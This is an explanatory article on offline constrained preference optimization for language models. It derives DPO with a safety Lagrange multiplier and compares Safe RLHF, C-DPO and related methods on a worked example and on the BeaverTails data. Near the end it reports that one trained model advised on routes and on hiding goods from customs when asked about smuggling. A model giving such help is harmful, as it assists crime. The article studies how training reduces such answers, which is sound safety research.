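# Constrained preference optimization for language models without online reinforcement learning

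## The constrained training problem and its exact solution

Constrained preference optimization fine-tunes a language model to make its answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmfulness at or below a limit the developer chooses. The model learns from preference data, which show which of two answers people judged better. In the offline form, these data are collected before training and the model generates no new answers during training, whereas in online reinforcement learning the model keeps generating answers, receives scores for them and adjusts.

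The limit is needed because a more helpful response can also be more harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organized answer ranks higher on helpfulness, and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Training on the helpfulness ranking alone pushes the model toward the full answer. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and scored them with automatic models of helpfulness and harm. Ordinary preference training raised the average helpfulness score from 1.78 to 6.16 and the average harm score from 10.63 to 12.45, on a scale where any harm score above zero counts as unsafe. The increase in harm is small compared with the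 spread between single responses, which is around 19 points, but with 10,000 responses it is probably more than sampling noise. The model's responses to these prompts were unsafe on average both before and after the training.

With a constraint, the developer sets a limit on average harm and then calculates how much weight to give the harm score when subtracting it from the helpfulness score. A developer who instead picks the weight directly, say 2, doesn't know how harmful the resulting model will be.

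### The objective and the limit

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. This distribution, written π(y | x), is the model's policy. Training starts from a reference model, π_ref, which has learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The reward r(x, y) scores how helpful a response is. The cost c(x, y) scores how harmful it is, with positive values for unsafe responses. Some papers use a safety score instead, where higher is safer, and the cost is its negative.

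Annotators rarely hand out such scores. They compare two responses, and the usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of one point gives a response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves these chances unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies. This is harmless for the reward, but a limit on average cost makes sense only if zero has a meaning. Some further information, such as a safe/unsafe label on each response, has to supply that meaning.

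The remaining ingredient is a charge for drifting away from the reference model. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. A number β > 0 sets the strength of the charge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having it. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty a policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

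Put together, the problem is to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ limit,

where E averages over prompts and over the responses that the policy gives to them, and the KL term likewise averages over prompts.

Dai and colleagues first proposed a stricter constraint, requiring a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They then constrained the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every response meets the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from the same objective, with the constraint on average cost. It also mentions two alternatives to that constraint. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs and not only its mean.

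A small example shows the difference between an average limit and a strict one. Suppose one prompt has three possible responses. A is helpful and unsafe, B is somewhat less helpful and safe, and C is a refusal. Let β = 1 and the safety limit be 0.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful, unsafe | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| B: helpful, safe | 0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| C: refusal | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |

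If A has probability p, the expected cost is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. The reference model has p = 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.5, so it exceeds the limit of zero before training. Meeting the limit requires p ≤ 1/3. A policy exactly at the limit therefore still gives the unsafe answer one time in three, because the safe answers' negative costs offset the unsafe answer's positive cost in the average. A developer who wants A to be rarer has to set a limit below zero.

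### Safe RLHF, the online procedure

Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) addresses this problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is the procedure that the offline methods try to replace. It trains a reward model on helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on harmfulness comparisons and safe/unsafe labels, which place the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. It then trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the two models score them, and PPO makes responses that score well more likely while limiting how far each update can move the policy. PPO also requires additional components, including critic networks that estimate how well a partial response will turn out. The frozen reference model must also run during training, because the KL penalty applies at every token.

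The score that PPO maximizes combines reward and cost with a weight λ, and λ changes during training. After each policy update, the procedure compares a moving average of the cost with the limit and sets

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α λ_old (average cost − limit),

where α is a step size. The weight rises while the policy is too harmful and falls once the policy is under the limit, and working with the logarithm keeps it positive. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this, each with newly collected annotations. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) carries the same alternating updates over to models that also take images. The price is computation and stability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, point out that alternating updates of policy and weight need not converge even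 when the underlying problem is convex, and that they are sensitive to their settings.

### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

Without the constraint, the objective has only a reward and a KL penalty, and the best policy has an explicit formula. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to derive direct preference optimization (DPO), which requires no reinforcement learning. Their derivation carries over almost unchanged to the constrained case.

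For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ_y π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of

Σ_y π(y | x) [ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, where it multiplies the denominator:

Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ).

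This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one. Let Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) be its sum, which goes by the name of partition function, and define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is a proper distribution, and the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π_r. This policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

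In the example, the products are 0.5 · e² ≈ 3.69 for A, 0.3 · e ≈ 0.82 for B and 0.2 for C. They sum to Z ≈ 4.71. Dividing gives the reward-only policy:

| Response | Reference | Reward-only training |
|---|---|---|
| A: helpful, unsafe | 0.5 | 0.784 |
| B: helpful, safe | 0.3 | 0.173 |
| C: refusal | 0.2 | 0.042 |
| Expected reward | 1.30 | 1.74 |
| Expected cost | 0.50 | 1.35 |

Both averages go up, as they did in the Llama 2 measurement.

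Three responses are easy to sum over. For a real language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, and nobody can compute it. DPO avoids the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. The chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is then

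σ( β log( π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) ).

In the example, the log ratio is log(0.784/0.5) ≈ 0.45 for A and log(0.173/0.3) ≈ −0.55 for B. Z cancels when we subtract them, leaving a difference of 1, equal to the gap between the two rewards.

What remains is ordinary statistical fitting. Let π_θ be a language model with trainable weights θ, and let y_w and y_l be the winner and the loser of a stored comparison. Maximum likelihood then means minimizing, on average over the dataset,

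−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ).

This is the DPO loss, a binary classification loss on stored pairs that requires no reward model and no new responses. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with larger updates for pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order.

The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is optimal for whatever score generated the preferences in the data. If annotators ranked responses by helpfulness, DPO yields the optimal policy for helpfulness. In the example, that policy gives the unsafe answer 78% of the time.

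### Bringing the limit back in

The classical way to handle a constraint is to turn it into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ ( E[c(x, y)] − limit ),

with a number λ ≥ 0, the safety multiplier, as the price per unit of expected cost. For a fixed λ the term λ · limit is a constant. Maximizing over policies is then the same KL-penalized problem as before, with r − λc in place of r. The derivation above goes through word for word, and the maximizer is

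π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β ) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0 this is the reward-only policy. As λ grows, probability moves from responses with high cost to responses with low cost.

Each λ gives one candidate policy, but the solution of the constrained problem could in principle be a distribution that no λ produces. Strong duality rules this out. The dual function g(λ) is the largest value that the Lagrangian can take at a given λ. Any policy that respects the limit has E[c] − limit ≤ 0, so the term −λ(E[c] − limit) can only add to its score. Therefore, for every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is at least the best value achievable within the limit. Strong duality means that the smallest of these upper bounds equals that best value. When it holds, the policy π_λ at the λ that minimizes g solves the constrained problem.

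Liu and colleagues prove that strong duality holds for this problem. The objective is concave in the probabilities because the reward part is linear and the KL part contributes a second derivative of −β/π(y | x), which is always negative. The expected cost is also linear in the probabilities. By a standard theorem, strong duality then follows if the problem satisfies strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, which means that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. (Liu and colleagues print the condition as an excess cost of at most some ε > 0, which a policy above the limit could satisfy. The excess must be at most −ε for the theorem to apply.) The condition holds in the example because a policy that always refuses has a cost of −1. In practice, it rules out limits so low that no policy gets under them.

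Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for several safety constraints at once, with one multiplier for each. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) adds that the optimal policy is unique, because the objective is strictly concave, and uses the slack in Slater's condition to derive an upper bound on the correct multiplier. The correct multiplier is zero if reward-only training already respects the limit. Otherwise, the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit exactly.

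The analysis so far assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A neural network can represent only some of these distributions, and the objective is generally not concave in its weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows that strong duality also holds for parameterized policies, under a version of Slater's condition for that narrower class.

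Safe RLHF, as Dai and colleagues implemented it, optimizes a slightly different objective, so its optimum differs somewhat from that of an offline method with the same nominal β and cost limit. They divide the combined score r − λc by 1 + λ to keep the size of updates steady, and they apply half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. Relative to r − λc, the KL penalty therefore has a coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2. This equals β at λ = 1 and grows with λ, so a larger multiplier also keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

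### Missing labels and an unknown multiplier

Running DPO with r − λc as the score requires preference pairs whose labels follow that score. Liu and colleagues note that the labels in a stored dataset usually do not. Annotators compare responses on helpfulness or on harmlessness, and none has ranked them by helpfulness minus λ times harm.

In the example with λ = 1, the combined scores are 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Labels that follow these scores would favor A over B 12% of the time. Helpfulness labels favor A over B 73% of the time, and harmlessness labels do so 5% of the time. No single mix of the two kinds of label matches the combined scores on both this pair and B versus C. A mix of about one helpfulness label to nine harmlessness labels comes close to 12% for A over B, but it favors B over C only 52% of the time, while labels that follow the combined scores would do so 73% of the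 time.

The other gap is the value of the multiplier λ. Huang and colleagues stress that an arbitrary fixed λ does not in general lead to the solution of the constrained problem, and in the example neither λ = 0 nor λ = 1 does. At λ = 0 the expected cost is 1.35, far over the limit. At λ = 1 the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.153, 0.680 and 0.167. Its expected cost is −0.54, well within the limit, but its expected reward drops to 0.99, below even that of the reference model. The expected cost falls steadily as λ rises, so the correct value lies between 0 and 1. Trial and error would find it quickly for three responses, but for a language model each trial is a training run, and the correct value changes whenever the developer changes the limit, β or the reference model.

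Every offline method for this problem has to supply the missing labels, the missing multiplier λ, or both. Some relabel the stored pairs using scores from reward and cost models, some compute λ before training, and some rearrange the loss so that it can use helpfulness comparisons and safety labels directly.

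## Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

Public preference data usually carry one label for helpfulness and another for safety. Dai and colleagues collected the two labels separately because annotators judge each quality more consistently than they judge overall preference. Their annotators agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, but on only 61.65% of overall preferences. In the researchers' own spot checks, the approval rate was at least 90% for the separate labels and below 80% for the combined one.

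With a combined label, each annotator also has to decide how much harm a gain in helpfulness is worth, and the developer can't undo that decision. Separate labels let the developer choose the safety limit after annotation.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) compares fine-tuning Alpaca-7B, an early open instruction-following model, on combined labels and on separate ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained with PPO on combined labels beat the original in 65% of comparisons on helpfulness and 69% on harmlessness. The model trained with Safe RLHF on separate labels won 86% and 83%. The algorithms differed too, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

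### What a record contains

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry contains a prompt, two responses, and labels for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. In the running example, a typical entry would label A as the more helpful response and B as the safer one, and would also label A unsafe and B safe.

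Dai and colleagues adopted a two-stage annotation scheme from BeaverTails. Annotators first check the prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. They label the response "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category, so a reply that defuses a dangerous question can still be safe. They then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. An annotation firm tested about 200 candidates and kept 70, who had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answer keys.

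A safe response always ranks above an unsafe one on harmlessness. The safety preference therefore adds information beyond the safe/unsafe labels only when both responses in a pair have the same label, which is usually the case. In the first round of data for Safe RLHF, both responses were safe in 41% of pairs, both were unsafe in 44%, and the remaining 15% were mixed.

The BeaverTails dataset is larger, and its main release has 333,963 safety annotations of 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons on each of the two criteria. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later release with 265,000 question-answer pairs, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law, and severe harm has widespread and lasting effects on groups. About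 72.5% of the unsafe answers are classed as moderate. Humans and AI models annotated this release jointly. Some of its 166,800 comparisons have separate labels for the two criteria, and others have a single combined label.

Annotators in the main BeaverTails release agreed on 81.68% of safe/unsafe labels, but on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. These low rates are compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, in which annotators often disagree when two responses have similar scores. If the scores differ by one point, each annotator picks the better response 73% of the time, and two annotators agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61. Careless labeling could produce the same rate, so the agreement rate alone can't show which explanation is correct.

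### How often the two preferences conflict

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as a pair on which two criteria favor different responses. The conflict rate in PKU-SafeRLHF can be roughly estimated from an experiment in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO on the harmlessness labels alone. On held-out pairs, training shifted the model toward the response labeled safer in 95.6% of cases and toward the one labeled more helpful in 51.4%. The shift therefore disagreed with the harmlessness label on 4.4% of pairs and with the helpfulness label on 48.6%. If both test sets contain the same pairs, or similar ones, the two labels must differ on at least 44% of them (48.6 − 4.4) and at most 53% (48.6 + 4.4).

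A conflict rate near one half does not by itself show a severe trade-off, because unrelated labels would also conflict about half the time. In the running example, B and C are equally harmless, so the safety preference between them is random and conflicts with the helpfulness preference half the time, even though B is more helpful and no more harmful. Between A and B, where there is a real trade-off, the preferences conflict 71% of the time. The clearest kind of conflict, where an unsafe response is more helpful than a safe one, can occur only in mixed pairs, so it affects at most 15% of the first-round Safe RLHF data.

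Some researchers remove conflicting pairs before training. Under the Bradley-Terry model this amounts to choosing a safety multiplier. Suppose that annotators judge the two criteria independently, and keep only the cases where both labels favor the same response. For A and B, both labels favor A with probability 0.731 × 0.047 ≈ 0.035 and both favor B with probability 0.269 × 0.953 ≈ 0.256. Among the surviving labels A wins 12% of the time, which is exactly the rate for the combined score r − λc with λ = 1. The same holds for every pair, because the odds of the two labels multiply:

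e^(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) · e^(−(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂))) = e^((r − c)(x, y₁) − (r − c)(x, y₂)).

In the example, λ = 1 is too cautious for a limit of zero.

This may help explain why experimental results are mixed. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) reports that more conflict in the training data worsens the achievable combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, but that less conflict narrows the range of trade-offs a developer can reach by changing the weights. The calculation predicts this narrowing, since both sets of labels follow the same combined score after filtering. Vu and colleagues found that discarding all conflicting pairs can remove useful training signal and lower performance.

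### Where zero cost lies

Like any score learned from comparisons, the cost has no fixed zero: safety preferences determine it only up to a shift f(x), which can vary from prompt to prompt. Here are two cost functions for the running example that no quantity of preference data can tell apart:

| Costs of A, B, C | Chance of judging A more harmful than B | Expected cost of the reference model | Policies that meet a limit of 0 |
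|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 95% | 0.5 | Those that give A at most one time in three |
| 5, 2, 2 | 95% | 3.5 | None |

Safe/unsafe labels settle the matter. If annotators label B and C safe, these responses should have negative costs, which rules out the lower line.

The signs alone don't determine where zero lies, because adding any constant between −2 and 1 to every cost keeps A's cost positive and the other two negative. Dai and colleagues resolve this with an assumption about noise. They treat each safe/unsafe label as a comparison with an imagined response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The chance that an annotator labels a response unsafe is then σ(c(x, y)), or 88% for a cost of 2 and 27% for a cost of −1. Shifting the costs would change these percentages, so the frequency of the labels determines the zero exactly.

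The loss for Safe RLHF's cost model C adds the two kinds of evidence. Let y₁ be the more harmful response of a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss for the pair is

−log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ C(x, y₂) ).

The first term of the loss fits the preference, and the other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. If A is unsafe with a cost of 2 and B is safe with a cost of −1, the terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. With costs of 5 and 2, the preference term is still 0.05, but the term for B rises to 2.13 and the total to 2.18. Training therefore moves the costs back toward 2 and −1.

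Dai and colleagues trained a model on safety preferences alone, without the label terms. It correctly predicted 69.5% of held-out preferences but only 55.4% of safe/unsafe labels, little better than guessing. With the full loss, accuracy in the same round was 74.5% on preferences and 95.6% on labels. In the two later rounds, label accuracy was about 85%.

Labels without preferences were also a weak substitute. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model. In the BeaverTails experiments, Ji and colleagues used the highest probability from 14 classifiers, one per harm category, as the cost. This gave a harmlessness win rate of 64.5% against Alpaca-7B, compared with 82.6% for Safe RLHF. Label frequencies could in theory identify the whole cost function, but annotators label each response only a few times,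 and giving two clearly unsafe responses the same label doesn't show which is worse.

### Limits relative to the reference model

Huang and colleagues avoid the missing zero by changing the constraint. They require the trained policy to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin b. In terms of cost, the condition is

E_ref[c(x, y)] − E_π[c(x, y)] ≥ b,

where the two averages use the same prompts and the responses come from the reference model and the trained policy respectively. Any shift f(x) appears in both averages and cancels.

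In the running example, the absolute limit of zero corresponds to b = 0.5, because the reference model's expected cost is 0.5. With the shifted costs 5, 2 and 2, the reference model has an expected cost of 3.5, and a policy that gives A one time in three has an expected cost of 3, which is again 0.5 lower. Both cost functions therefore give the same constraint and the same optimal policy.

When the zero is known, the two forms are mathematically equivalent. When it is unknown, a developer can still require an improvement of half a point but cannot check whether that is enough. Even a large improvement on a very unsafe reference model may leave the new model unsafe. Most developers presumably want an absolute limit, which requires safe/unsafe labels or a cost model trained with them.

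### What data each method needs

The offline methods differ in how much of a PKU-SafeRLHF entry they use. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) points out that C-DPO, the method of Liu, Zheng and Sun, needs judgments of both helpfulness and safety on the same responses. MODPO, an extension of DPO to several objectives, and PeCAN, the preference-based method of Huang and colleagues, also need both. Huang and colleagues' other method, MoCAN, replaces the human labels with scores from existing reward and cost models.

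Wachi and colleagues' own method, SACPO, trains for one criterion and then the other, so the two datasets need not share prompts. It can therefore use data such as HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where Bhandari and colleagues found a prompt overlap of only 0.86% between the two parts. SACPO can also use unpaired data through Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a loss for single responses marked desirable or undesirable. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO needs ordinary preference pairs and a safe/unsafe label for each response, and it swaps the winner and loser of a pair when only the loser is safe.

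| Data | Methods | Can the labels locate zero cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Both preferences on the same pairs, plus safe/unsafe labels | Safe RLHF | Yes |
| Both criteria judged on the same responses | C-DPO, MODPO, PeCAN | Not from preferences alone |
| Separate preference datasets, possibly with different prompts | SACPO | No |
| Unpaired good/bad marks, possibly with different prompts | SACPO with KTO | Yes, if the safety marks mean safe and unsafe |
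| One preference per pair, with safe/unsafe labels as the only safety data | SafeDPO | Yes |

Safe RLHF fits its reward and cost models separately and could in principle also use a separate dataset for each. C-DPO sets an absolute limit on cost, so its cost scores must come from a source with a meaningful zero, such as Safe RLHF's cost model. Among the kinds of data that provide a zero, SafeDPO's are the cheapest to collect, but they don't rank the two responses in a pair by harm when both have the same safety label.

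### Weaknesses of the data

Noise is hardest to correct in the smaller BeaverTails release, where a single annotator judged each question-answer pair. The larger release has 3.34 annotations per pair on average, so some of the noise can be averaged out. But its annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, and averaging does not remove any bias they share.

Helpfulness labels may also reflect safety. Annotators see the safe/unsafe labels when they rank responses for helpfulness, and Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that annotators could find the two criteria hard to separate, so they wrote guides with examples. The evidence on whether this worked is mixed. Ji and colleagues report that helpfulness scores in BeaverTails had no significant correlation with the safe/unsafe label. But when Bhandari and colleagues trained a model only on helpfulness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, it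 also moved toward the safer response in 73.5% of harmlessness pairs, compared with 41.1% in the same experiment on HH-RLHF. If helpfulness labels closely followed safety, a model trained on harmlessness should predict them well, but it scored 51.4%, barely above chance. Any influence of safety on the helpfulness labels is therefore probably modest.

The BeaverTails prompts are also narrow. They are opening questions from red-teaming dialogues, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, and they average about 14 words. The expected cost is an average over prompts, so meeting a limit on this set is weak evidence about cost in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues criticize the BeaverTails prompts for limited quality and diversity. Their later release covers a wider range of topics and lengths, but a single model, Alpaca3-70B, wrote 63.6% of the new prompts.

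The responses come from Alpaca-type models, which are Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. BeaverTails sampled at a high temperature to get varied answers, and some of the text was garbled. The later release reduced the share of garbled and unclear text by 32%. Training a current model on these pairs adjusts its preference between two texts it would rarely write, and an offline method generates no new ones to compare.

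## Relabelling preference pairs and updating the safety multiplier in a loop

Constrained DPO (C-DPO), the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces the human labels on the stored pairs with new ones computed from the combined score r − λc. To find λ, it repeatedly trains a policy with λ fixed, measures how harmful the policy's responses are, and adjusts λ.

### One round

Before the loop starts, a reward model and a cost model score every stored response once. Each round then has four steps:

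1. Compute r_λ = r − λc for both responses in each pair and draw a new label, so that y₁ wins with probability σ(r_λ(x, y₁) − r_λ(x, y₂)).
2. Train a policy on the new labels with DPO.
3. Sample responses from the trained policy and average their costs.
4. Set λ_new = λ + α (average cost − limit), where α is a step size.

Step 2 uses the DPO loss from the first section, with y_w and y_l now the winner and loser under the new labels. DPO yields the optimal policy for whatever score generated the preferences, so the result should be π_λ, the best policy at that multiplier. Liu and colleagues prove this, assuming the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for r_λ and there are enough of them to recover r_λ.

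After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest average reward among those whose measured cost is below the limit. C-DPO is not strictly offline, because step 3 generates new responses, which affect λ but are never added to the training data.

### Why the slack is the gradient

Step 4 is gradient descent on the dual function g(λ), which has its minimum over λ ≥ 0 at the correct multiplier. Its gradient is the slack in the constraint:

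dg/dλ = limit − E[c(x, y)], with responses drawn from π_λ.

The function g(λ) is the highest value of E[r] − β KL − λ(E[c] − limit) over all policies. A small increase in λ penalizes excess cost more, which lowers this value by E[c] − limit per unit of λ if the policy stays fixed. The increase also shifts the best policy toward lower cost, but this shift doesn't affect the slope of g, because small policy changes around a maximum have no first-order effect on the value.

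In the running example, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 while keeping the reward-only policy lowers the value by 0.1 × 1.35 = 0.135. Switching to the best policy for λ = 0.1 recovers only 0.008 of that. If λ rises by 0.01 instead, switching to the best policy recovers about a hundredth as much.

The argument holds only if training has found the best policy for the current λ. If training stops early, the measured slack is not the exact slope of g.

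### The loop on the running example

With a step size of 0.2 and a starting value of zero, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | λ | Chance that the new label favors A over B | Probability of A | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 0.784 | 1.74 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 55% | 0.618 | 1.54 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 42% | 0.492 | 1.39 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 35% | 0.421 | 1.31 | 0.26 |
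| 5 | 0.59 | 32% | 0.383 | 1.26 | 0.15 |
| Solution | 0.66 | 27% | 0.333 | 1.20 | 0 |

The first update adds 0.2 × 1.35 = 0.27 to λ, and the second adds 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17. The steps shrink as the excess cost shrinks, and near the solution each one closes about 40% of the remaining gap. λ doesn't come within 0.01 of the correct value until the ninth round, and each round is a full training run.

All of these policies are above the limit because λ approaches 0.66 from below, so the algorithm would have no policy to return, however many rounds it ran. Starting from λ = 1 avoids this because λ then falls toward 0.66, and the expected costs in the first three rounds are −0.54, −0.40 and −0.28. A developer who uses C-DPO's selection rule should start with a multiplier that is too high.

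Increasing the step size to save rounds can prevent the loop from converging. With a step size of 1.5, λ jumps from 0 to 2.03, then to 0.57, 0.86, 0.33 and 1.42, and it never settles. With exact training and a small enough step, the loop converges because g is convex and smooth. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* nevertheless lists C-DPO among the methods whose final policy has no convergence guarantee. It describes these methods as taking only a few policy steps between updates of λ. C-DPO's published algorithm instead solves the DPO problem in every round, so the criticism applies to it only to the extent that real training doesn't fully solve that problem.

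### How Liu and colleagues ran it

Liu and colleagues trained their Llama 2 model on 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails, with β = 0.1 and a cost limit of zero. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and needed only one 40 GB graphics processor. They used public reward and cost models trained on the whole BeaverTails dataset. λ started at 0.5, with a step size of 0.04. Over 15 rounds it settled near 0.4, which it reached in rounds 8 and 9.

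Each round, they estimated the average cost by sampling 1,000 prompts from the training set and generating four responses to each. The standard deviation of cost across responses is about 17 points, so the standard error of the average is around 0.3 if the 4,000 responses are independent, and up to 0.5 if the four responses to a prompt are very similar. With a step size of 0.04, this noise moves λ by only 0.01 to 0.02 per round. The starting value of λ didn't matter much either. Plain DPO, which corresponds to λ = 0, had an average test cost of 12.45, so one step from there would have brought λ to 0.04 × 12.45 ≈ 0.5.

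Liu and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher combined score as the winner, whereas the theory draws the labels at random. DPO infers the size of a score gap from how often one response beats the other. If one response always wins, no finite gap fits the data, and training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart for as long as it runs. How far the policy moves from the reference model then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

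In the running example, A's combined score is higher than B's only while λ is below 1/3. With fixed winners and unlimited training, the policy always answers A, at a cost of 2, if λ is below 1/3, and always answers B, at a cost of −1, if λ is above 1/3. No λ gives a cost of zero. With a step size of 0.2, λ goes from 0 to 0.4 and then cycles through 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 forever.

Real data are more forgiving. The label on a pair flips at

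λ = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / (c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)),

which differs from pair to pair, so the average cost can change gradually as λ rises. Training also stops long before the probabilities reach zero or one. The update in step 4 then still works as a feedback rule, because a higher λ makes more of the safer responses winners. But the proof that the trained policy is π_λ no longer applies, and the value of 0.4 belongs to this particular training setup. Huang and colleagues draw their labels at random, as the theory requires.

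### The effect of λ

On the 2,000 test prompts, the average scores were:

| λ | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |

The three rows are comparable because Liu and colleagues also relabeled the data for plain DPO, using only the reward model. Raising λ from 0 to 0.4 lowers cost by 13 points and reward by 1.9, and raising it from 0.4 to 1 lowers cost by another 9 points and reward by another 1.4. In both ranges, reward falls by about 0.15 points for each point of cost removed. Even at λ = 1, reward stays above the reference model's 1.78, whereas in the running example λ = 1 pushed reward below that of the reference model.

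C-DPO selects the policy at λ = 0.4 for a limit of zero, although the policy's average cost is close enough to the limit that sampling error matters. This policy still gives many harmful answers. Its costs have a standard deviation of 16.7 points, compared with 12.4 at λ = 1. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, the model trained at λ = 1 warned of criminal penalties and discussed licenses and customs clearance. The model trained at λ = 0.4 gave advice on choosing a route and hiding the goods from customs officials.

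The evidence that λ controls the trade-off is fairly strong, since the differences in cost are large and go in the predicted direction. However, three multipliers are too few to show the shape of the trade-off curve, and Liu and colleagues used only one random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The reward and cost models that labeled the training data also scored the test responses. The table therefore shows that training moved the policy toward responses that these two models score better, but people might judge the responses differently.

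### Weaknesses of the loop

The most obvious weakness is how much training each update requires. Liu and colleagues list up to 3,000 training steps for a DPO run, with 16 pairs per step, or about three passes through the 15,000 pairs. If every round used all 3,000 steps, finding λ took 15 such runs. Huang and colleagues object that this is a great deal of computation to get the slope of a function of one variable, which they estimate from stored scores before any training.

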